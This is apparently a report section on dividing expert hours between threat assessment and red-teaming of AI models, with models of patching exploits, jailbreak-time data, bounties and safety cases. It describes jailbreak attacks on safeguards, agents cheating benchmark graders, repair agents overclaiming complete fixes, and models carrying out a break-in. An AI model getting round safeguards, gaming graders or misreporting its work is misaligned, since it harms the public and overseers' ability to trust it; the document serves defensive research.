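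The study can also be used to check the bottleneck that analysts identified for Tern, which was moving from one machine to the rest of a network. Only 54 of the 832 attackers used Claude to do this, while 69% used it to develop tools such as malware. But those 54 had a higher average risk score than the users of any other technique. This is consistent with the analysts' choice of bottleneck, although part of the score measures how harmful the requested help was, and the study can't show how many of the other attackers would have failed without a model.

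Misuse reports are more useful for testing assumptions about who misuses models and how than for deciding which rare catastrophe is most likely. They have already given developers reason to add trained scientists and state-sponsored hackers to threat models that concentrated on beginners. They can also reveal categories of harm missing from the industry's shared list. Anthropic found six operations connected with conventional weapons, in China, Russia and Yemen, that a developer could easily have missed if its investigators had searched only for the harms on that list.

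## Whether fixing exploits lowers the risk of misuse

A developer can pick the right threats and still gain little from red-teaming if attackers respond to each fix by switching to another exploit. The AI Security Institute expected this even after OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.6. How much safer a fix makes a model depends largely on how many other attacks it also stops.

### One attack or a whole family

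Suppose 1,000 different attacks work against Tern. They fall into 20 families of 50, and all the attacks in a family exploit the same weakness. Tern's red team finds an attack 100 times, each time at random from the original 1,000, so it sometimes finds one it has already dealt with.

If each fix stops only the attack that the testers found, any given attack has a 99.9% chance of surviving each find. After 100 finds, the expected share of attacks still working is 0.999^100, or about 90%. If each fix stops the attack's whole family, any given family has a 95% chance of surviving each find, and the expected share still working after 100 finds is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

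That 0.6% is an average of six missed attacks. About 89% of the time the testers miss none of the 20 families, and otherwise they nearly always miss one, with all 50 of its attacks. Someone who knows an attack from the missed family can still use it after the developer fixes the other 19.

Fixes may also work only some of the time. If each fix had a 50% chance of eliminating the family it targeted and otherwise did nothing, about 8% of the attacks would remain on average. Some families are harder to find than others. A family that accounted for one find in 1,000 would have a 90% chance of remaining after all 100 finds, even if every fix worked.

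### A theory of finding and fixing

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove general results about this process. They call a group of attacks that a single repair can stop a "patch region". Testing runs in rounds, and they make three assumptions about it:

- In every round, the defender has at least some minimum chance of discovering each attack that still works.
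- The defender repairs whatever it discovers before the next round.
- Later updates never undo earlier protection.

If the number of possible attacks is finite, a defender who meets these conditions will eventually stop all of them, with probability 1. Majumdar and Chavan also bound how long this can take. If there are *A* attacks, each with at least a chance *ε* of discovery per round, the probability that any still works after *t* rounds is at most *A* × (1 − *ε*)^*t*. When each repair clears a patch region, the same reasoning applies to the number of regions instead of attacks.

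They also calculate the average time to finish when each round produces one random find, as in the Tern example. While *k* of the *A* attacks still work, a find is new with probability *k*/*A*, so the next new one takes *A*/*k* rounds on average. Adding these waits gives an average total of *A* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*A*) rounds. For Tern, that is about 7,500 rounds if the engineers stop 1,000 attacks one at a time, and 72 if they clear 20 families.

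The guarantee is weaker if the number of possible attacks keeps growing, as it does when a model gains new tools or can handle longer conversations. The defender will still stop each attack eventually, but there may always be another that works. For example, if the defender works down an endless list, removing one attack a day, the attacker can always use one further down.

Testing also has to continue. The chance of discovering an attack can fall over time, but not so fast that the chances add up to a finite total. If a developer tests heavily before launch and then almost stops, it may never find some attacks. OpenAI planned to run automated red-teaming continuously after release, according to its *GPT-5.6* safety report. Reports of real misuse can also lead to discoveries, but only after an attacker has succeeded.

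### When an attacker gives up

Majumdar and Chavan then ask how much a defender should spend. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it. The defender first pays for two things: finding a vulnerability before an attacker does, and repairing it quickly if the attacker gets there first. The attacker sees this and decides how much effort to put into searching. Searching is not worthwhile if

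*d* × *r* ≥ *v* × *e* / *c*

where *d* is the defender's rate of discovery and *r* its rate of repair after a break-in. On the attacker's side, *v* is the gain for each unit of time that the exploit works, *e* is how quickly a unit of effort finds one, and *c* is what that effort costs.

In the main example, *v* is 4 and the other quantities are 1, and the attacker finds the vulnerability before the defender half the time. If the defender doubles both *d* and *r*, their product reaches 4 and the attacker gives up. The same spending would not deter an attacker who gains four times as much from the exploit. That attacker would keep searching and still beat the defender to the vulnerability half the time.

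Quick repair is valuable even when it does not make break-ins rarer. Majumdar and Chavan compare a defender who can spend on both discovery and repair with one who can spend only on discovery. In one case, both have a 58% chance of a break-in, but the expected time under attack is 0.25 units for the defender who can spend on repair and 0.58 for the one who cannot. These numbers are illustrative and were not fitted to data.

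Deterring attacks can also cost more than the losses it would prevent, in which case the defender does better to accept some attacks. Because outsiders suffer much of the harm from misuse, a developer that counts only its own losses will tend to spend less on protection than the public would want.

### Where real models depart from the theory

The first assumption fails for any attack that no tester would think to try. Outside testers and several independent methods of discovery make such failures less likely, because the theory requires only that at least one method keeps a real chance of finding each attack.

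The second assumption is hard to check, as the AI Security Institute found with OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5. Even a successful retest is limited evidence, because a model's answers vary.

Protection also may not last, because further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Testing a new model against old jailbreaks, as OpenAI did with Astra, can reveal that an old attack works again, but a developer can only rerun the attacks it has recorded. Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping a growing set of harmless requests alongside the attacks, so that a filter can't pass by blocking everything.

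The game also has a single attacker who must do the whole search. With jailbreaks, one skilled person can do the search and publish the result, which everyone else can then use with almost no effort. A safeguard that would deter each attacker working alone may not deter a group that shares exploits.

### How far a repair reaches

There is some direct evidence on whether fixes stop whole families of attacks, though most of it comes from settings unlike a commercial chatbot. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) studied the automatic graders that decide whether an AI agent has completed a test task. Agents can often cheat these graders. The researchers had one AI agent look for cheats and another repair the grader, with a check after each repair that honest solutions still passed.

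On one benchmark, where all the tasks share a grader, publicly known cheats worked 62% of the time before the repairs and never afterwards. On a more varied benchmark of 77 tasks, the success rate fell only from 50% to 39%. Repairs protected more tasks when many depended on the same piece of code than when each had its own weaknesses. In one task from a wider survey, agents found three unrelated ways to cheat, so closing one would have left the other two open.

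A misuse classifier is like the shared grader in that one fix applies to every conversation. But people can ask for help with an intrusion in far more ways than an agent can submit a solution to a programming task, and the classifier's output often depends on a guess about the user's purpose. The more varied benchmark may therefore be the better guide to whether fixing exploits lowers the risk of misuse.

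Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested repairs to language models themselves. They collected 50 harmful answers from each of four small open models and applied four methods that change a model's internal activity while it runs. For every harmful prompt they wrote 19 close variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. The unrepaired models refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful prompts and variants, and the repaired models refused between 59% and 96%, depending on the model and method. The repairs therefore also worked on variants of the original prompts, but each variant made the same request as its original, so the test did not cover attackers who change their whole approach.

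### Harmless requests that a fix blocks

Canesse and colleagues also wrote ten harmless prompts for each harmful one. Five shared the harmful prompt's structure and five reused its most alarming words. The models answered at least 97% of these harmless prompts before the repairs and between 28% and 96% afterwards. The method that lowered one model to 28% also made it refuse 87% of the harmful prompts, so a developer that counted only blocked attacks would have judged the repair a success.

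Standard benchmarks did not always show the damage. One repair lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it cut the share of harmless neighbouring prompts the model answered from 97% to 71%. Some combinations of model and repair method did much better. One model, repaired with the method that worked best for it, refused 93% of the harmful prompts and still answered 94% of the harmless ones.

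Commercial developers mostly use different repairs on much larger models, so these percentages don't apply to their products. But the problem also occurs in those products, for example with Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 and the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol. If a fix to Tern is too broad, hospitals may be less able to find their own weaknesses.

### Time to break a safeguard

The clearest sign that safeguards have improved is that experts need longer to get past them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked across requests about biological misuse on the first system, but needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

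Xander Davies, who leads the red team that did this work, gave further comparisons in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), where he called expert time a "pretty rough metric".

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
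| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

These figures do not show what fixing exploits achieves by itself. The first row compares two different products, which the institute does not name, rather than one model before and after repairs. Several companies had also added new layers of protection, such as real-time monitoring, while working harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks, and the institute cannot separate the effects of the two.

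The progress seems to come more from deliberate work on safeguards than from smarter models. In data from a public competition, a model's general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Davies attributes the large gains to companies' investment in preventing a few kinds of misuse. The institute adds that developers may find it easier to build safeguards for subjects with few harmless uses, which may help explain why biological safeguards are ahead of others.

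Davies says his team has also developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. If his testers were more skilled when they attacked the second system, the rise from ten minutes to seven hours understates how much stronger its safeguards were. The institute later needed six hours for GPT-5.5, but that test concerned cyberattack rather than biology, so the shorter time does not show that safeguards weakened.

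The number of expert hours needed to find a jailbreak may soon be a less useful measure of how hard a system is to attack. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, computing power replaces much of the skilled labour an attack requires.

Developers had made their models much harder to break, but the institute's skilled team had still found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by December 2025. The information these attacks extracted was nearly as accurate as the answers of an equally capable model without safeguards.

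### Paying outsiders to look

Developers also offer the public money for exploits. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a bounty for GPT-5.5, with testing from 28 April to 27 July 2026. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get the model to answer five prohibited biology questions without triggering moderation, and smaller awards for partial success. The offer covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and applicants needed relevant experience.

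OpenAI's bounty required one prompt to work on all five questions, which directed the money towards weaknesses that affect many requests. It could also attract people with ideas that OpenAI's staff lack, which makes the assumption about discovery more realistic. The bounty's terms do not show how well GPT-5.5 resisted attack.

A paid prize would prove that one such weakness existed in one product, but an unclaimed prize would be harder to interpret because skilled people may not have tried to win it. Suppose an expert whose time is worth $500 an hour expects to need 40 hours and thinks the chance of winning is one in four. The work would cost $20,000 of the expert's time for an expected prize of $6,250, so the expert doesn't try. The exploit may well exist anyway, and a criminal who expects to earn more from it would still look for it.

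### Repair against an attacker who keeps trying

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, examined what happens after a flaw is repaired. They had AI agents attack and repair five pieces of software. Some of the flaws were real ones that the researchers had reported privately and that had no public fix, so the agents could not look up the answers. In one experiment, the agents attacked and defended over many rounds. The attacker could read the defender's changes, and each round began with the software as the previous round had left it.

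The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defending agent changed the code before the attacker responded. This overstates how often attackers got past a working repair, because the researchers also counted a round as an attacker win if the repair failed to build or broke the software's normal functions. They reviewed only five of these rounds in detail. The rounds also belonged to continuing sessions, so a defender that misunderstood a flaw could lose several in a row for the same reason.

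In one round that they did review, the repair stopped the original exploit, the attacker read the repair, and a later attack succeeded. In a separate analysis, Heldt and colleagues looked at how often another exploit succeeded in periods of testing when the original exploit no longer worked and nobody was changing the software. This happened in 92 of 524 periods (18%). Some of these periods came in the middle of a repair, and many came from the same sessions, so 18% is not a failure rate for finished repairs. The result does show that developers should test a repair with more than the original exploit.

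The defending agents also often overrated their own work. In the tests on unpublished flaws, nine of the 12 agents that claimed a complete repair and whose scores are known received less than full marks. A developer that lets AI agents repair its safeguards would need someone else to check the results.

The study concerns flaws in software, and its results are hard to apply to jailbreaks for two reasons. Engineers can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code and remove it, whereas a model's willingness to answer a harmful request has no such location, which could make jailbreaks harder to repair. But the attacking agents in the study could read every change, while people who attack a commercial model usually see only whether it answers, which should make jailbreak repairs harder to bypass. The 115 wins therefore cannot be used to estimate how often jailbreak repairs fail. The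 lesson that still applies is that the attacker should get to try again after a repair.

### Most attackers and the determined few

Making jailbreaks take longer reduces misuse if most attackers give up easily. In the earlier example, 100 groups a year would try to use Tern for extortion, and its help would add an estimated 20 percentage points to their chance of success. Suppose 80 would give up on Tern after an hour, 19 after a week, and one would never give up. If a jailbreak takes ten minutes, all 100 get help, and Tern adds 20 successful attacks a year. If it takes seven hours, only 20 groups get help, and Tern adds four.

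Publication can undo this. If one of the 20 attackers posts its jailbreak online, the other 80 can copy it. If those 80 spread their attempts evenly over the year and the developer takes six months to close the jailbreak, this adds about eight attacks. Closing it within a week reduces that to about 0.3. Quick repair is therefore valuable even if the developer expects attackers to find another exploit eventually, as Majumdar and Chavan's game also suggests.

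This reasoning works for extortion and fraud, where many groups each do limited harm. It is less reassuring for an engineered pandemic, because the one group that never gives up could do most of the damage. Seven hours, or even seven weeks, is a small obstacle for a well-funded team planning a project that will take years. A developer might still detect and ban such a team while it searches for a jailbreak, but that depends on monitoring and investigation, not on fixing the previous exploit.

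People who can't get help from one model may use another, as the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report did, or continue without one. So a developer that sees less misuse of its own model can't assume that attacks have fallen by as much.

The evidence supports fixing exploits to reduce casual and moderately persistent misuse of a developer's own service, especially when one fix covers a family of attacks. Much less evidence supports relying on fixes against a skilled group with plenty of time. No available study has measured whether a series of fixes reduced actual attacks.

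### Copied weights and open models

Developers can repair only the copies of a model that they control. The UK AI Security Institute notes that if testers find a weakness in an open model, the developer can't fix it in copies that other people run. The same is true of stolen weights, so even if a developer spent a year closing Tern's exploits, the fixes would not change a copy that had already been stolen.

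Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a partial exception, because it leaves less for an exploit to unlock. The institute describes early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning some harmful skills while preserving useful ones. It is unclear how precisely or how well this works in practice.

Open models also limit how long repairs to a closed model remain useful. The institute's report put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months, based on outside data. During this period, which the institute says is sometimes called an "adaptation buffer", strong safeguards on the leading models can keep a new capability from becoming cheap and widely available. If an open model matches Tern after six months, fixing Tern's exploits protects hospitals from that capability for about six months. The benefit depends on whether the hospitals use that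 time to secure their networks.

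## Letting threat assessment direct red-teaming

If an open model is likely to match Tern within six months, Tern's red team should spend those months on the exploits that matter most, and someone has to work out which those are. People who hold the third view of how to divide expert hours therefore treat threat assessment and red-teaming as stages of one process. Analysts choose the targets, testers attack them, and the analysts use the results to correct the threat model. Developers still have to divide expert hours between the two stages, because an hour spent picking a target can't be spent on an attack.

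### Red-teaming that stops at the model

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that AI companies have narrowed what red-teaming means. In the American military, the term came to cover groups trained to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, preferably before anyone carried it out. AI companies mostly use red teams to look for flaws in models they have already built.

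Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming at two levels. Micro-level (model) red-teaming looks for unexpected abilities and failures in the model. Macro-level (system) red-teaming covers seven stages in a product's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, for example, the team asks whether the problem needs AI and what the product must never do. During maintenance, it checks whether staff get so many false alarms that they could miss a real one. Much of this macro-level work is what this report calls broad threat assessment.

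The Hugging Face break-in supports their criticism. A tester looking for jailbreaks in OpenAI's models had no reason to examine the systems on which the company ran its evaluations. Majumdar and colleagues include the security of the development environment in macro-level work, although they were concerned about outsiders tampering with code, whereas the models themselves carried out the break-in.

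They also recommend that what the company learns about how people will use a product should set the priorities for testing the model, and that flaws in the model should prompt a new look at the wider risks. However, they don't report a trial of the scheme, and a small team could use up its whole budget on the seven stages. They tell organisations to rank problems by risk but give no method for doing it. They also concede that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI systems, whose behaviour is probabilistic.

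### Threat models as a way to set priorities

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) takes its method of prioritising tests from conventional security. A company's systems offer far more ways in than a red team has time to try, so the team chooses a particular kind of attacker, works out that attacker's goals, resources and usual methods, and attacks the system in the same way. This focuses the team's time on the weaknesses that a real attacker is most likely to use.

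They make three recommendations for AI red teams:

- Write a threat model that is as specific as possible, and keep to it.
- Build profiles of attackers from threat intelligence and from records of activity on the company's own systems, and update them often.
- Weigh the harm from each vulnerability against the chance that someone will exploit it, and attack the worst ones first.

Their main evidence that AI teams don't already work this way is a comparison of 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported the planning stage before an attack, when a cyber team agrees the scope and threat model with the system's owner, and no cyber paper reported an attack on an AI component. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) also describes most work on generative AI as focused on jailbreaks, with little threat modelling, but the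 literature comparison it summarises is probably the same one.

Published papers are a poor guide to what companies do privately. OpenAI, for example, profiled likely attackers before it tested GPT-5.3-Codex. But *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds that teams without a threat model tend to cover risks that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance, or have caused public controversy. These teams may miss serious threats that meet none of these criteria.

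### One turn of the loop

Tern's analysts have a threat model in which beginners use Tern to take over a hospital's network and extort money. To turn it into a test, they list the requests these beginners would need answered, including harmless-looking ones spread over several weeks. They also decide what would count as a useful answer.

The attacker in the threat model determines what the testers may use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes separate red-teaming specifications for different classes of adversary, from persistent groups without state backing to the best-resourced states. Testers playing the strongest states would get insider credentials, physical access to facilities, full knowledge of the system, and the network access an unknown software flaw might provide. Testers playing Tern's beginners would get an ordinary account, a small budget and any jailbreaks circulating online.

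The wording of the testers' instructions matters too. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took five sets of instructions from real exercises and had an AI model rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For each of the 45 versions, an attacking model produced 100 attacks, and the researchers tried each attack on five open models, making 22,500 attempts.

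Instructions that named either only a broad kind of harm or one precise harm led to more successful attacks than moderately specific instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they explicitly defined harm. The attackers were AI models, so human testers may respond differently, and a higher success rate does not mean that the attacks found more serious problems. Still, Tern's analysts have some reason to give their testers either a broad brief or a very exact one.

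Suppose the testers then discover that Tern, once connected to a hospital's IT support system, will repeat passwords that employees have pasted into old messages. The analysts had assumed that most beginners would fail to take over the network because they could not exploit its software, but a beginner with a valid password may not need to. The analysts add this route to the threat model, capability testers measure how far a beginner can get with it, and the next red team concentrates on connected tools. A finding can also lower a threat's rank if the answers the testers extract are of little use to an attacker.

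*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a real evaluation of a model for uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Evaluators divided the question into criteria they could test separately. The developer then trained the model on adversarial examples aimed at the routes the evaluators had found, and updated its content moderation. The paper calls for mitigation and a retest before broad deployment wherever evaluators find material uplift. Nobody carried out the attack plans, so the evaluators had to judge how dangerous the plans were without knowing whether they would have worked.

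Developers can easily leave out the last step, in which a finding changes the threat model. An engineer fixes the exploit and closes the report, which the analysts may never see. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study had committed to using red-team findings to update their threat models. One remedy is for testers to record which assumption in the threat model each exploit supports or contradicts.

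### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Executives may not know what to do with a list of exploits, even when a threat model produced the red team's targets. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could turn red-team results into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The paper's example is a hypothetical AI assistant that would help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

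Threat-model experts first write a set of requests that represents the path to harm. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer these requests, in any order, while the developer records how long this takes. Constant account bans would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer lets them carry on and adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get round the identity checks on new accounts. The red-teamers should be more skilled than the novices they represent and should not own shares in the developer, because shareholders may gain if the product is released.

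This produces a curve that relates time spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests answered. The developer puts the curve into a risk model:

expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × *P*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful attempt, and *P* the average chance of success. *P* depends on how long novices keep trying and on how their chances improve with time. The developer calculates the expected harm with the protected assistant and with no assistant at all, and the difference is the risk that the product adds. (One printed equation seems to use the wrong success curve for the case with no assistant, but the definitions make the intention clear.)

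The safeguards reduce risk by causing delay. If a novice could get *r* requests answered in *r*/*Q* days without safeguards, and evading the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days, the novice needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the same chance of success.

For example, suppose 100 novices a year attempt some harm, each with a 5% chance of success without AI. The assistant's help raises the chance to 15%, but only after it has answered 60 requests. Without safeguards, that takes 20 days at three requests a day. If 50 of the novices would persist for 20 days, the assistant adds five successes a year. Suppose the red team then finds that evading the safeguards takes another 40 days. If only ten novices would persist for 60 days, the assistant with safeguards adds one success a year.

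Testing continues after release, and testers may search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as real attackers could. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was soon enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is arbitrary and that their method works badly for harms that need few requests or happen fast. This could be a problem for extortion with Tern, which might take only days.

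The weakest inputs are those that red-teamers can't measure. Experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist, how likely they are to succeed without AI, and how much damage they would do. In the example, if 30 novices would persist for 60 days instead of ten, the assistant adds three successes a year, even though the red team's result is the same. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its six assumptions are false, though developers can choose cautious ones.

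One of those assumptions is that AI does not change the number of attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) drops it and estimates three effects of AI separately: a higher chance of success, more attacks, and attacks on larger or better-defended victims. This is more realistic for Tern, but the estimates again come from experts, who judge how much a given benchmark score would change each quantity.

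The safety case also assumes that the assistant adds to risk only by helping novices along one known route. A developer could have estimated the risk from novices correctly and still missed the working scientists in Anthropic's biological misuse cases.

Finally, the developer needs a limit to compare the result with, or it can't use the result to decide whether to release the product. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

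### How accurate an assessment has to be

Assessment has to be accurate enough to be worth the red-team hours it uses. To see how accurate that might be, suppose a developer has 1,000 expert hours and faces two threats. One will cause a loss of 100 if nobody works on it, the other is harmless, and each is equally likely to be the serious one. Red-teaming the serious threat for *h* hours and fixing what the testers find leaves e^(−*h*/500) of the loss. The first 500 hours therefore reduce the loss from 100 to about 37, and the next 500 reduce it to about 14.

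Without an assessment, the developer's best option is to split the hours evenly, because the first hours spent on each threat reduce the loss the most. Whichever threat is serious then gets 500 hours, which leaves a loss of 100 × e^(−1), or 36.8.

Now the developer spends 200 hours on an assessment that names the serious threat with probability *q*. It gives *x* of the other 800 hours to the named threat and the rest to the other one. The expected loss is

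100 × [*q* × e^(−*x*/500) + (1 − *q*) × e^(−(800 − *x*)/500)]

The best *x* is the point at which the developer gains nothing by moving another hour between the threats. At that point the two terms inside the square brackets are equal, which gives

*x* = 400 + 250 × ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))

The best *x* reaches the maximum of 800 hours when *q* is about 0.83. For smaller *q*, substituting the best *x* into the first formula gives an expected loss of 200 × e^(−0.8) × √(*q*(1 − *q*)). For larger *q*, the named threat gets all 800 hours, and the expected loss is 100 × [*q* × e^(−1.6) + (1 − *q*)].

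| Assessment | Hours on the named threat | Hours on the other threat | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 on each | 500 on each | 36.8 |
| Right 60% of the time | 501 | 299 | 44.0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 747 | 53 | 35.9 |
| Right 95% of the time | 800 | 0 | 24.2 |

The assessment is worth the 200 hours it uses when the expected loss is below 36.8. This requires √(*q*(1 − *q*)) to be below about 0.409, so *q* has to be above about 0.79. An assessment that is right 60% of the time is better than a coin toss, but it leaves the developer worse off than no assessment.

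The required accuracy is lower when red-teaming works slowly. With 2,000 in place of 500, an even split with no assessment leaves an expected loss of 77.9. After an assessment, the developer should give all 800 hours to the named threat once *q* is above about 0.6. The expected loss is then about 100 × (1 − 0.33*q*), which is below 77.9 when *q* is above about 0.67. Later hours on a threat achieve almost as much as early ones in this case, so the developer loses little by concentrating on one threat and gains more from knowing which to choose.

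The assessment has to be more accurate if the developer already has a good idea of the answer. If experienced testers could pick the serious threat 70% of the time without any analysis, they would divide the 1,000 hours accordingly and leave a loss of 33.7. With the original 500 in the formula, the 200-hour assessment would then have to be right about 83% of the time. If the developer could use one assessment for four releases, each release would account for only 50 of those hours, and an assessment starting from even odds would be worthwhile if it were right more than about 65% of the time.

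Nobody has measured *q* for a real threat assessment, and the mixed record of past forecasts gives no reason to assume that it is above 0.79. The model also leaves out several things:

- **Unlisted threats.** If the serious threat is a third one that nobody has listed, both plans leave the whole loss. An assessment might add it to the list, and so might a tester with an open brief, but the model gives neither any credit for this.
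- **Lead time.** The model counts the hours an assessment takes from red-teaming but not the extra months it can give engineers to build safeguards, so it undervalues early assessment.
- **Changing capabilities.** A new model or tool can make the harmless threat serious after the analysts have finished. An assessment that was right for one release may be wrong by the fourth.

The hours are not fully interchangeable either. A virologist who stops writing threat models doesn't become an expert at jailbreaks.

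### One mistaken belief in every test

A developer that lets analysts direct all its red-teaming may repeat the analysts' mistakes in every test. Suppose five red teams all attack the threat chosen by one group of analysts, who are right 80% of the time. All five teams would miss the serious threat 20% of the time. If the teams chose threats independently and each was right only 60% of the time, all five would miss it about 1% of the time. Real teams have similar training and read the same reports, so the true figure would be higher, but their errors would still overlap less than if they all followed the same instructions.

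Overconfidence makes this worse. In the allocation model, a developer that thinks its analysts are right 95% of the time spends no hours on the other threat. If the analysts are right only 70% of the time, the expected loss is 44.1, compared with 36.8 with no assessment. Reserving 80 of the 800 hours for the other threat would reduce the loss to 42.1. If the analysts really were right 95% of the time, reserving those hours would raise the expected loss by 2.6.

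Some evidence suggests that instructions narrow what testers find. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and concluded that the instructions implicitly limit which harms an exercise can reveal. The Concept similarly narrowed what Israeli analysts looked for in 1973.

Sinha and colleagues discuss a related objection, that borrowing the structure of cybersecurity could hold back AI red-teaming while the technology is changing fast. They reply that attackers use the easiest way in, whether through the AI or the ordinary software around it. This is a good reason to test both together, but it doesn't answer the worry that a fixed threat model will narrow the search. They do allow speculative threat models for discovering new kinds of attack.

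A developer should therefore let some testers choose which harms to look for, without showing them the threat model. If these testers keep finding serious problems outside the threat model, that is evidence that it is too narrow. No study shows what share of testing hours should go to this work. A developer could start with a tenth and adjust it according to what the testers find.

### Sharing the assessment with governments

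Some developers may lack the information to do broad assessment well, however much time they spend on it. A company can't tell from its own users' requests whether a hostile state is developing a pathogen, or what attackers are doing on a competitor's service. OpenAI's investigators, for example, could not see the espionage campaign that Anthropic found in 2025.

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues argue that governments should lead this work. They say companies lack classified threat intelligence and have little financial incentive to study what an enemy might build with a model unlike their own. OpenAI partly agrees. Its *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists access to classified intelligence among the US government capabilities that no private company can replicate.

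But governments can't do it alone either. When Zelikow and colleagues wrote in December 2024, governments lacked the technical teams and infrastructure, and a few companies had most of the expertise in evaluating AI products. Zelikow and colleagues therefore propose a partnership in which companies do much of the technical work. The partnership's evaluators would be separate from the industry's regulators but could pass on relevant information.

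Developers already share some information with one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities under an agreement announced in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. In testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026), who works for the Forum, distinguishes this private channel from the Forum's public publications. Sinha and colleagues give an example of poor coordination in which researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data and OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had the same one.

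The US government has plans for information sharing too. Cybersecurity Dive reports that President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre on AI security, the first such centre devoted to a technology instead of an industry. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that proposed a centralised federal body on AI and cybersecurity. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the federal hub for information about AI risks. The office would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, which has better information about the industry.

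Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that such arrangements leave a gap because they concentrate on cyberattack or cannot handle classified material. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, proposes an AI threat fusion centre that would start with biological risks. Its staff would combine intelligence with companies' findings, assess risks, test models in classified facilities and pass on warnings in a crisis. Companies would report suspicious patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and what their models can do, but not proprietary information or logs that identify users.

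A centre like this could improve the weakest part of the safety case. Red-teamers can measure how long a jailbreak takes, but intelligence agencies are more likely to know which groups are trying to obtain a weapon and what is holding them back. Even the agencies may have little idea how many lone novices would try to obtain one.

Hersman expects few company staff to get security clearances, for which only US citizens would be eligible. Most red-teamers would therefore see a less classified summary, which may be too vague to turn into a test. Export-control law can also make it risky for a company to report a finding about weapons, and companies that pool information may face antitrust questions. She thinks removing some of these obstacles may require new legislation.

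The centre would also need companies' trust, which the government damaged when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a jailbreak. Hersman would prohibit using shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement. That would make companies more willing to report problems, but officials who learned of a dangerous model might have to rely on its developer to act. Zelikow and colleagues handle this better by letting evaluators inform regulators, although companies might tell the evaluators less.

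If every developer takes its test targets from one centre, a mistake by the centre could misdirect red-teaming across the whole industry. Developers should treat the centre's assessments as one source for their threat models and keep their own investigators and undirected testers. They would still have to assess fraud and other harms themselves, since a centre concerned with weapons would not cover them.

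### When to change the division

A developer can decide in advance what would lead it to move hours from one kind of work to another. The signs in the table are based on the arguments and evidence for each kind, but nobody has measured how large a shift each sign justifies.

| Sign | Move hours towards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators find misuse by a kind of attacker missing from the threat model | Threat assessment | Red-teamers may be testing against the wrong attacker |
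| A new model or tool can do something that earlier ones could not | Threat assessment | The old ranking of threats may be out of date |
| Testers take much longer to find each new exploit | Threat assessment | It matters more where they spend the remaining hours |
| Two assessments in a row leave the test targets unchanged | Red-teaming | A third is unlikely to change them |
| Engineers add or rebuild a major safeguard | Red-teaming | Nobody yet knows how well it works |
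| A universal jailbreak appears online | Red-teaming | Any attacker can copy it |
| Undirected testers keep finding serious problems outside the threat model | Undirected probing, then threat assessment | The threat model is too narrow |

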